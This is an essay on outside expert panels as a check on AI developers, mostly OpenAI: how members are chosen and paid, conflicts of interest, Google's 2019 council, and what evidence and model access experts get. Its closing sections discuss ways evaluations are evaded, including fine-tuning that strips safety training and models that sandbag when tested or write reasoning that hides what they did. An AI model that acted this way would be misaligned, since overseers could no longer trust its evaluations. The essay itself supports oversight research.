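# Outside expert panels as a check on AI developers: who is chosen, what they see, what they can decide and what is published

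## What an outside expert panel is and where it sits in a release decision

An outside expert panel is a group of specialists whom a company appoints, but does not employ, to advise on its decisions. Companies that build the most capable AI models consult such groups, alongside their own staff and directors, on whether a model is safe to train further or to release. They may know things the company does not, for example about biological weapons or how states break into computer networks. It is hard to tell from outside the company whether their advice changes what it does.

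On 28 May 2024, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions" (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, who is also the chief executive. Five senior employees also sat on the committee, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safeguards and report to the board. The announcement ended by saying that OpenAI would also "retain and consult" safety, security and technical experts from outside the company, including two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Joyce was already advising the company on security.

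OpenAI did not say how many experts it would consult, what questions they would answer, which models or documents they would see, what it would pay them, or whether they would report to anyone in writing. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) quoted TechCrunch's remark that the company "hasn't detailed the size or makeup" of the group, and Data Phoenix, a newsletter, found the details too sparse to work out the experts' role. OpenAI promised a public update after the 90 days, but only on the recommendations that the board adopted, so advice that the committee or the board turned down might never have been made public.

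Altman left the committee in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair (Fortune, 2024). A year later, California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI take a new corporate form, according to Fortune (2025).

### The path of a release decision

Where an outsider's advice could enter a release decision depends on the company's own procedure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the fullest public account of such a procedure and sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. It covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs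 sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

The current text dates from 15 April 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out in September 2026 that the company had gone 17 months without updating the policy after promising to review it at least once a year. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was working on a new version. OpenAI still named the same two oversight bodies in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, so the 2025 text remains the best guide to who decides.

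Outside experts can contribute before there is a particular model to assess. OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track and writes a threat model for each, an account of how the capability could lead to severe harm. It takes feedback on this work "where appropriate" from academics, independent domain experts, industry bodies and the US government. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across OpenAI, then approves the threat models. Advice at this stage would be almost invisible later, but it may matter more than comments on a finished model, because OpenAI will not have a test for a danger that is missing from its threat models.

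Once a model exists, technical staff put it through automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the SAG, which can either decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive can include consultations with experts, attempts by specialists to draw out harmful behaviour, laboratory studies and third-party assessments. Outsiders can therefore take part at this stage too, mostly when the SAG wants more evidence than the automated tests supply.

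In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time, because of Astra's cybersecurity abilities. For Critical models, the 2025 policy requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. An expert who persuaded the SAG that a model was or was not Critical would therefore affect whether development had to halt.

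When a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that sets out how harm could occur, the measures against each kind of harm, how well those measures work and how much risk remains. The SAG decides whether the safeguards suffice, with "advice of internal or external experts" where needed. OpenAI may have third parties stress-test the safeguards, and the SAG "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence. This last provision comes closest to a role for an expert panel, but it is optional, and the SAG weighs any opinion alongside other evidence. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose more safeguards or different release conditions.

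The policy gives the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can accept or reject the SAG's recommendation and accept whatever risk remains, so an outside expert who writes an opinion for the SAG is advising a group that itself only advises. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final ruling the group needs. The chair in April 2025 was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which, in the policy's word, has no power to "filibuster".

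OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above management. It can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's policy does not provide for outside advice at either of these stages. This seems inconsistent with May 2024, when OpenAI attached its outside experts to the SSC. The SSC may well still consult outside experts, since the policy does not forbid it, but the procedure does not show whether it does.

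Outsiders give input in this process only if someone inside the company chooses to ask for it, and the newer documents are looser still. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and with a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain describes the new framework as a watered-down version of the older policy, with OpenAI saying only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from third parties. Breaching the new framework exposes the company to penalties under the California law, so the weaker wording has the clearer legal force. In its November post OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas the 2025 policy has the SAG review the reports for every deployment it covers. The post could be loosely worded because it was for general readers, but taken literally, it would make outside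 opinion an optional part of a review that is itself optional.

### Four questions that separate a panel from its neighbours

An outside body's name is a poor guide to what it does. In October 2026, three dismissed employees called a group of prospective visitors to OpenAI "auditors", while the company called the same people "assessors" and the press called them "evaluators". A better way to classify these bodies is to ask who appoints them, what they see, what they can decide and what they may publish. The answers below are typical, but some contracts and laws differ.

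| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it can decide | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert panel | The company | What the company shows it | The content of its advice | What its terms allow |
| Board committee | The board | What it requires from management | Matters within the board's authority | Little; the company usually speaks for it |
| Outside evaluator | The company, by contract or invitation | A model or records, within an agreed scope | Its own findings | A report, often after the company has checked it |
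| Auditor | The company, sometimes under a legal duty | Evidence that bears on a set standard | Whether the company meets the standard | An opinion or a summary |
| Government institute | The state | What law or agreement opens to it | Its own findings, plus any powers in law | What the government releases |

A plain example of a panel is OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The company assembled a group of researchers who study how technology affects emotions and mental health, and asked them to advise it, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with its products. They are outsiders, the company picked them, and their task is advice. (Their subject is the design of products for ordinary users, some distance from the severe harms of the Preparedness Framework.)

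The main difference between an outside evaluator and a panel is that the evaluator produces evidence. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. Their job was to find out what had happened. A panel uses findings like theirs to recommend what the company should do. One group can do both, and embedded assessors, evaluators who work with a company's internal systems or staff over a period of time, may give a good deal of informal advice.

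Auditors apply existing standards. The 2025 policy calls for third-party auditors to check OpenAI's security controls against relevant standards, a narrower job than advising on whether to release a model. A government institute is accountable to the state. The US example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Its work includes evaluating frontier models for capabilities that bear on national security.

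An outside panel is most easily confused with a board committee, because the same person can move from one role to the other. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board includes the SSC, announced that Paul Christiano had joined that board. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems in line with human interests, and was a senior technical adviser at CAISI. He has the expertise a company would want on an outside panel, but he is part of an internal safety body because he sits on the SSC as a director and shares its authority to delay a release.

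### Independence and influence

A panel's value depends on its independence and its influence, which people often confuse. Independence is the freedom to reach and state an unwelcome finding without losing pay, position or access. Influence is how much the panel's advice changes a decision from what the company would otherwise have done. A panel of tenured professors who take no fee may be completely independent without affecting any decision, while a chief executive's old friend may have great influence despite being hardly independent.

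In September 2026 OpenAI introduced its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* as an "independent" group that would guide the review and communication of the company's mathematical results. The group may be independent, but calling it so does not make it so. To find out, one would need to know who pays the members, who can remove them, and whether they would keep their access to unpublished results after making a public statement that was awkward for the company.

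Influence is harder to measure because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the panel. Suppose a company plans ten releases. Panel A approves all ten and the company goes ahead with them, so the panel has changed nothing. Panel B objects to three of the same ten plans, and the company holds back one of those three and releases the rest. The company and Panel B agree in only eight of the ten cases, but Panel B has changed a decision. Measuring influence by how often a company and its panel agree would wrongly rank Panel A higher.

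The opposite error is also possible. Staff who expect a panel to object may fix a fault before the panel sees the model. The panel then approves and the record shows no disagreement, even though the expected review led to the fix. Agreement is therefore compatible with a great deal of influence or with none. To tell which, one needs to know what the company intended before it heard the advice or began to anticipate it.

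In the dispute of October 2026, OpenAI's agreement with an open letter's recommendations could easily be mistaken for evidence that the letter influenced it. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, and they said this was a pretext. The open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, urged the company to embed third-party auditors, keep its models open to monitoring and protect open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI agreed with the recommendations. But Altman had publicly promised the outside access on 12 September, before the letter, and the company said it was already finalising contracts in a reply reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*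 that OpenAI would have declared its support for these proposals whether or not it strongly supported them. The letter may still have had a useful influence by making the promise harder to drop, but the company's agreement is not evidence either way.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) asked the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and it makes sense to judge the developers' advisers the same way.

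### Two hard cases

The committee of May 2024 is the easier of the two to classify. Of its nine original members, six worked for OpenAI, counting Altman, and the other three were directors. The SSC was therefore an internal safety body, even with outside consultants. Joyce and Carlin were specialists chosen by OpenAI, and the word "retain" suggests that they were paid and were not on the staff. But specialists whom a company consults separately, each on their own subject, are not a panel. They become one when the company puts a question to them jointly and they answer as a group, because only then is there a collective opinion that the company can follow or reject. OpenAI never said that it would consult Joyce and Carlin this way, so the arrangement is better described as outside advice to an internal committee, on terms that the public does not know.

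Joyce's position also raises a doubt about independence. He already advised OpenAI on security, so a review of its security safeguards might have required him to assess measures he had helped to shape. Nothing public shows that this happened.

The Mission Advisory Council cannot be classified, because there seems to be no public account of who sits on it, who chose them or what they do. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the council, the SSC and the SAG, and told them that "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The council has no place in the 2025 Preparedness Framework. The press did not explain it either. Financial Express listed it among the addressees without comment, KJZZ wrote of OpenAI's "safety leadership", and the *Wall Street Journal*, as thezvi quoted it, wrote of board members and safety committees. The council's name resembles that of the mission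 alignment team, a group of seven employees that OpenAI broke up in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, but nothing else connects the two.

The letter does not make clear whether the council's members are employees, directors or outsiders. Its writers worked at OpenAI until the week before and presumably knew which bodies mattered. They wrote that everyone on the email thread understood how unprecedented the Hugging Face investigation had been, which suggests that the council's members knew something of the company's internal affairs. The phrase "oversight responsibility" does not identify the members' status either, since they use it for both a board committee and a group of OpenAI leaders. If the members are outsiders whom OpenAI appointed, the council is an outside expert panel, possibly one with a wide view of the company, but if they are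 staff, it is one more internal safety body. Until OpenAI says which, the council cannot count as an example of outside advice.

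## Choosing the experts: appointment, pay and conflicts of interest

A company can shape the advice it gets by choosing its advisers. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines these choices in detail. The paper uses "ethics board" to mean any group that exists to promote a company's ethical behaviour, including a committee of employees, but most of what it says about membership also applies to an outside expert panel. Its recommendations are based on examples and general reasoning rather than measured results, so they are best read as informed judgement.

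### Who appoints the members

A company's directors can appoint the first members themselves, as the directors of Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, did for its ethics board on AI and policing. Alternatively, the company can set up a formation committee to find them. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram. Schuett and colleagues lean towards a formation committee, because choosing well takes time and expertise and a bad first choice can finish a board off. They would let the board fill later vacancies itself, since a company that fills every vacancy can gradually change the board's direction. (A board that picks its own successors may of course pick people who think as it does.)

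The Oversight Board's sitting members, Meta's directors and the general public can all nominate new members, and a committee of the board then checks nominees' qualifications and background. Open nominations are a weak safeguard if the company still makes the final choice.

### A worked example of selection bias

Suppose that ten candidates are equally qualified and equally honest, and differ only in how readily they object. Score each from 0, for someone who would never object to a release, to 1, for someone who would object to every release. If the scores are random draws from an even spread between 0 and 1, the lowest will on average be 1/11, the next 2/11, and so on up to 10/11. A company that appoints the three candidates least likely to object gets an expected average of

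(1/11 + 2/11 + 3/11) ÷ 3 = 2/11, or about 0.18.

Three members drawn by lot would average 0.5.

If the riskiness of planned releases is spread evenly over the same scale, and a member with score *w* objects whenever the risk exceeds 1 − *w*, a member with a score of 2/11 objects only to the riskiest 18% of plans. On the company's chosen panel, at least two of the three members object to 18% of plans, and at least one objects to 27%. For a panel drawn by lot, the expected figures are 50% and 75%.

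The three panel members have said only what they believe. The company could also have chosen them without being devious, by preferring experts it already knows or finds constructive to work with. Candidates may partly select themselves too, since a specialist who thinks badly of the company is more likely to decline.

The example is useful for comparing rules of appointment, although it exaggerates how precisely a company can know its candidates' scores. An average of 0.5 is not an ideal, since a company may have good reason to avoid someone who objects to nearly everything. If a third party draws five of the ten names by lot and the company picks the three most lenient of those five, the expected average rises to 0.33. If the company may only strike out the three sternest candidates before a draw, it rises to 0.36. Even partial control therefore keeps the average well below 0.5. If open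 nominations enlarge the pool from ten to thirty while the company keeps the final choice, the average falls to about 0.06, because the company has more lenient people to choose from.

### Skills, size and time

Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. They also advise companies to consider candidates' diversity, seniority and public reputation. Directors and managers are more likely to listen to senior people, which matters most when a board can only advise. However, junior people often do the actual work.

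Deciding whether to release a model requires specialized skills. A virologist can judge a biological risk but has little to contribute on how a model might break into a computer network. A panel of eight may have only one or two members who can judge any particular question. The boards that Schuett and colleagues compared ranged from 8 members at Google to 22 at Meta. A larger board has room for more specialists and is less affected if one member has a conflict of interest, but a smaller one reaches agreement more easily.

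None of the external boards in the comparison seemed to require full-time work. Members of Meta's Oversight Board worked part-time, while Axon's board held two official meetings a year, with occasional contact in between. Two meetings a year might be enough to comment on a company's general policy, but are hardly enough to examine the evidence on each new model. People who could give more time usually have other jobs, and hiring several of them full-time is a significant expense for a company.

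### Pay, terms and removal

Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting attended, and travel expenses, so a member who attended both meetings earned $15,000. Members of Meta's board reportedly received six-figure salaries. Schuett and colleagues think unpaid service is reasonable only where the work is light. Paying more for more work creates a trade-off, because the members who do the most work, and so understand the company best, also have the most pay to lose by offending it.

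One remedy is for the company to pay panel members indirectly. Meta put several years' funding for its Oversight Board into a trust in advance, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts the members. The board's annual budget was $20 million. Meta could not easily cut a member's pay after an unwelcome ruling, although it would eventually have to decide whether to refill the trust.

How the company calculates panelists' pay also matters. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out any work for which payment depends on the outcome. Apollo is a paid outside evaluator, but the same rule would suit a panel. It would exclude a bonus paid when a model is released and, arguably, payment in the company's shares, which could gain value if the launch succeeds.

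Members of Meta's board serve for three years and can be reappointed twice. Whoever decides on reappointment has some hold over a member whose term is ending. A single longer term would avoid this but would keep a poor appointee for longer. Schuett and colleagues would allow a board to remove a member only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of its code of conduct, and never because of the member's decisions on the merits. This protects individual members but doesn't help if the company can abolish the whole panel.

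### Shares, consultancies and later jobs

Outsiders can infer little about a panel member's independence from a modest fee if the company also pays the member for something else. Apollo Research therefore accepts no grants or investments outside its evaluation contracts from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also bars staff with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation. A panel could apply both rules to its members, and drug regulators already screen their outside advisers for such interests.

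An expert can also have a financial interest through a family member. In 2024 the outside evaluator METR published an online biography of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. A rule limited to a member's own shares would not have covered this interest. Disclosure lets readers discount what someone says about those companies, but it does not remove the interest.

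Later employment is harder to regulate, because an expert who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be agreeable, and that hope won't appear on a disclosure form. The usual answer is a cooling-off period, such as a promise not to work for the company for two years after leaving the panel. This would deter some good candidates, since AI companies are among the main employers of people with these skills.

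Paul Christiano's career shows how people move between AI developers and government. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, before his government work and his seat on the foundation's board. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a return affected his work in government. But outsiders cannot check what an official privately expects, and a cooling-off period would spare them from having to guess.

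### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019), Google's head of global affairs, described it as an addition to the company's internal procedures for applying its AI principles. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* traced the idea to Google's wish to avoid another backlash like the one over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which it had supplied AI to analyse drone images.

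Google's council had eight members. Packt Hub described Alessandro Acquisti as a behavioural economist and privacy researcher, Bubacarr Bah as an applied mathematician, and De Kai as a researcher in language processing and machine learning. Luciano Floridi was a professor of philosophy and the ethics of information at Oxford. Exeter College, Oxford's *Professor Floridi appointed to Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019) listed facial recognition and fairness in machine learning among the subjects the council would discuss. The other members were Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher; William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone maker Trumbull; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Members were to serve through 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. VentureBeat (2019)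 reported that Google would publish a summary of their findings by the end of the year.

Two of the appointments caused trouble. Gibbens's company developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and MIT Technology Review called her a contentious choice because thousands of Google employees had protested against Google's drone work. Her business also gave her an ordinary conflict of interest. ITPro expected the council to consider questions such as whether Google should use AI to improve military drones. A recusal rule could have kept her out of that discussion and left her free to advise on other questions.

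James met far more opposition. Fortune (2019) reported that on 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter calling for her removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Common Dreams (2019) reported that nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates had signed it. Recusal could not have resolved this complaint, because the signatories objected to her having a seat at all.

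Acquisti had withdrawn by then or did so soon afterwards. Mobile World Live called it a resignation and reported his statement on Twitter that the council was not the "right forum" for work on key ethical issues. AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019) reported instead that he had declined Google's invitation. Either way, the council had lost one of its independent academics before its first meeting. The worked example shows the same self-selection, in which an expert who leaves in protest cannot object to anything the panel considers later.

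On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google added a note to Walker's post saying that the council "can't function as we wanted". The company ended the council, which had never met, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

Schuett and colleagues take the episode as evidence that the first appointments can decide whether a board survives. That seems right, but what Google should have done is less clear. Google has users of every political persuasion, so there is a case for including people with different politics on its council, and Schuett and colleagues recommend diverse boards. They also warn that very controversial members can drive others away, which may have happened here within days. A formation committee that sounded out employees and the other candidates beforehand would probably have discovered the opposition before Google published any names. Google could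 then have defended the choice or made a different one.

Google had appointed the council's members for the rest of the year, but their terms did not stop it from ending the council with a short blog post. A panel is better protected if it has a contract or a separate legal body behind it, because the company would at least have to break an agreement or wait for it to expire.

### OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council

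OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) that it "will be establishing" a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners. The council would begin with cybersecurity and later expand to other dangerous capabilities. Members would advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse, and what OpenAI learned from them would "directly inform" its evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI promised to share more soon.

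Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* repeated the plan on the day of the announcement, but there seems to be no further public information about the council, including a list of members, a charter or any advice attributed to it. This is weak evidence that none of these exists. OpenAI may have formed the council without publicity, announced its members somewhere that attracted little notice, or dropped the idea. It had named the members of its well-being council two months earlier, so it had no general policy of keeping advisers' names secret. Security specialists might have their own reasons to stay anonymous, but these would not prevent OpenAI from publishing a charter.

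The gap matters because a council of cyber defenders could have given useful advice when OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, less than nine months after the announcement. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a council existed at the time.

If OpenAI did form the council, it would also have needed conflict rules that cover more than shareholdings. In the same post, OpenAI announced a programme to give qualifying users and customers who work on cyberdefence access to enhanced capabilities in its models. Employers of practising defenders would typically want that access. A member could own no OpenAI shares, take no fee, and still have a professional interest in where the council drew the line between useful capability and misuse.

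### Are there enough unconnected experts?

Strict conflict-of-interest rules that exclude everyone with ties to frontier AI developers might leave too few candidates who understand the models well enough to judge a release. Schuett and colleagues say that the relevant expertise is scarce, and the careers of people like Christiano support this claim.

The objection is stronger for some subjects than for others. Universities, hospitals and governments employ many specialists in infectious disease and network security who have never worked for an AI company, and OpenAI assumed it could find experienced defenders elsewhere when it planned its Frontier Risk Council. Knowledge of how AI systems might speed up AI research is probably much more concentrated inside the companies. The objection also depends on the kind of tie. Experts can sell shares or refuse a fee and keep their expertise, but they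 can't undo four years as an employee, which may be how they gained that expertise.

A shortage of experts makes it harder for the company to pick a lenient panel. The three most lenient of five candidates have an expected average of 0.33, compared with 0.18 for the three most lenient of ten. This advantage may not hold if the ties common in a small field have already made all five more lenient.

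Recusal allows a company to appoint someone with a conflict and keep them out of the decisions it affects. Christiano's recusal is easy to misread because it restricts his government work, not his work for OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation described him as still working at CAISI, the US government institute, and added in a footnote that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This protects CAISI from a conflict created by his seat at OpenAI and leaves him free to take part in OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

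He has less formal power over the company than some reports implied. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the Foundation made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Under this arrangement, CAISI lost an experienced evaluator for every company's models. In any small field, recusal removes people from the questions they know best. A similar rule on the OpenAI side might cover any shares Christiano still holds from his years as an employee, which the Foundation did not mention in its announcement, but it could hardly cover his past research. He did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and a committee that excluded him whenever the method came up would lose much of the reason for appointing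 him.

Another answer is to refuse the companies' money altogether. METR, which tests models and reviews companies' risk assessments, says that it accepts no compensation for this work and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its income comes from donations by individuals, foundations and pooled funds, and a small part comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. The largest grant with a published figure came in 2024, when the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

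METR's *Why donate?* states that METR also cannot take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule seems to have been less strict in the past. In an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

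Some of those incentives remain. The companies give METR access to models and significant quantities of free tokens (the units used to meter model use), which METR spends on its own research and engineering as well as on evaluations. A company could withdraw both after a critical report, so although METR's funding policy protects its income, its access still depends on the companies' goodwill. METR's donors may also influence its findings. The Audacious Project money was for monitoring AI systems for dangerous capabilities, which gives METR some reason to keep finding that such monitoring is needed. But METR has many donors, and they do not profit from a model's release, so this seems a milder problem than being paid by the company under review.

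Apollo Research, by contrast, argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in larger and better-established industries, and generally asks its clients for the market rate. This position makes sense for a field that wants to grow beyond what donors will support. METR is a special case because donors pay its staff. Individual panel members without such backing would need another source of income, so a company that offered no fee would tend to get tenured professors, wealthy people and those whose employers wanted them on the panel.

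Several AI companies could contribute fixed sums to a shared fund that pays the members of all their panels. A company that disliked a report could not then stop its author's pay on its own, although the contributors would still share an interest in lenient reviews. Schuett and colleagues suggested a related arrangement, in which one external board contracts with several companies and builds up expertise over time. In 2023 they considered state funding implausible. METR now receives funding from Britain's AI Security Institute in addition to its European contract, so governments will at least pay for evaluation.

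Even if experts work unpaid or are paid from a pooled fund, a company can still choose lenient ones unless another body makes the appointments. Meta has only partly given up this control, because trustees formally appoint the members of its Oversight Board but Meta appoints the trustees. A scientific academy could choose more freely, though it would have preferences of its own, perhaps for eminent people over those with recent practical experience. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board, because its independence would make it a serious commitment.

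A company might be more willing to give up some of the seats than all of them. In the worked example, suppose that it appoints the most lenient of the ten candidates and an outside body draws the other two members by lot. At least two of the three would then object to about 39% of plans, compared with 18% when the company chooses all three and 50% when all three are drawn by lot. At least one member would object to about 70% of plans, close to the 75% for a panel drawn entirely by lot.

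## What experts must be able to see

Even a panel chosen entirely by lot would depend on the company for most of its evidence. The company holds the model, the test results and the records of past failures, and usually decides which of these the panel sees. It can therefore win approval for dangerous models from honest, competent experts without telling them anything false.

### Honest evidence that the company has chosen

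*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case, such as which forensic tests to run, and must report the full results to a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can choose an investigation that leads the judge to convict 60% of defendants.

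The same numbers work for a company and a panel. Suppose that 30 of every 100 models are safe enough to release, and that the panel approves a model when the chance that it is safe is at least half. With no evidence, the panel rejects every model. The company then picks a test that every safe model passes and that three in seven unsafe models also pass. Of the 100 models, 30 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones pass, and 40 unsafe ones fail. The chance that a model is safe, given a pass, is

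0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

A model that passes has a 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough for approval, so the panel approves 60 models, half of them unsafe. Three in seven is the highest error rate at which the panel will still approve models. If any more unsafe models passed, a model that passed would be less than 50% likely to be safe, and the panel would reject everything.

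The panel knows the test's error rate and why the company chose the test, and it has not reasoned badly. But it gets only 70 of its 100 decisions right (30 approvals and 40 rejections), the same number it would have got right by rejecting every model. The test has doubled approvals from the 30 that a perfect test would give to 60, without making the panel any more accurate.

The result assumes that the company and the panel start with the same estimate of how likely a model is to be safe, so the company has no private knowledge of its safety when it picks the test. It also assumes that the panel understands the test, that the company reports the test result truthfully, and that ties are decided in the company's favour. The company wants approval whether or not the model is safe. The threshold of one half means the panel considers holding back a safe model as bad as approving an unsafe one.

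This example is in some ways too generous to real companies, which may know a model's weak points before they choose the tests and can leave out an awkward result. But a company that would suffer from a disaster also has reason not to want a dangerous model approved. The example illustrates how control of the evidence works, but it can't be used to estimate how many bad models get through.

A stricter panel does better, up to a point. If it demands a 90% chance that a model is safe, the company's test can pass only one in 21 unsafe models, and the panel approves about 33 models, of which about three are unsafe. But if 90% of models are safe and the panel demands 95%, the company can use a test that 47% of unsafe models pass. If the panel would approve without any evidence, perhaps because earlier releases went well, the company does best by showing it no evidence.

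A panel with a perfect test would approve exactly the 30 safe models. If its test is imperfect, the result depends on when the company learns about it. Suppose every safe model passes the panel's test, half of the unsafe ones fail, and the test's errors are unrelated to those of the company's test. If the company has already settled on its own test, 30 safe and 15 unsafe models pass both, and approvals fall from 60 to 45. If the company knows the panel's test in advance, it can loosen its own so that 60 of the 70 unsafe models pass. The panel's test then catches 30 of those 60, and approvals return to 60. An imperfect test helps the panel only if the company cannot plan around it, or if it catches more than 40 of the 70 unsafe models by itself. The panel therefore needs enough access to devise new tests after it has seen the company's, and a right not to announce them.

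### What each kind of access lets an expert find

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is an early and influential paper on this problem. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and train it further. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to the model's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. It concludes that serious scrutiny requires both white-box and outside-the-box access, and that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had.

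*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system with less risk than deeper access. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. For a release decision about severe harm, Casper and colleagues have the stronger case, because although queries can reveal a dangerous ability, no finite number of them can show that a model lacks one.

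The least access a company can offer is a briefing, where staff present their conclusions and answer questions. A virologist might notice that the company has overlooked a route to a weapon, or that its conclusion does not follow from its tests. But an expert at a briefing is in much the same position as the judge in the example, and will rarely learn of a result the company left out.

Internal documents let experts examine the methods behind those conclusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review of this kind before the company released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone could download. OpenAI had trained the model towards harmful uses to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Over several weeks, outside assessors studied the test records and the method, and their comments led OpenAI to change the procedure. Reviewing documents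 was sensible because few outsiders had the resources to repeat the experiments. However, reviewers who only read documents can find faults in an argument but have to trust that the documents are complete and the numbers are right.

An expert who can use the model can test its abilities directly instead of taking them on trust. A network specialist, for example, can give it a real problem from work and judge the answer. But this testing tends to miss rare failures and deliberately hidden triggers, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. A refusal can also mislead the expert, because it may come from a filter around the model when the model itself could do the dangerous task.

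Companies also make "helpful-only" versions of their models, which answer harmful requests. OpenAI invited a panel of subject experts to try their own biological scenarios on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts scored how much the answers would help a novice and an expert like themselves. This let them judge the models' underlying ability, but not whether the public version's safeguards would hold, which requires access to both versions. Some abilities may also appear only after someone trains the model further. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

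A model may also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Its raw reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, can reveal this. OpenAI gave several assessors access to this text because some cases of sandbagging or scheming might be visible only there. The text is imperfect evidence because the reasons it gives may not match what produced the answer. A company could also train a model, accidentally or deliberately, to write reasoning that looks innocent.

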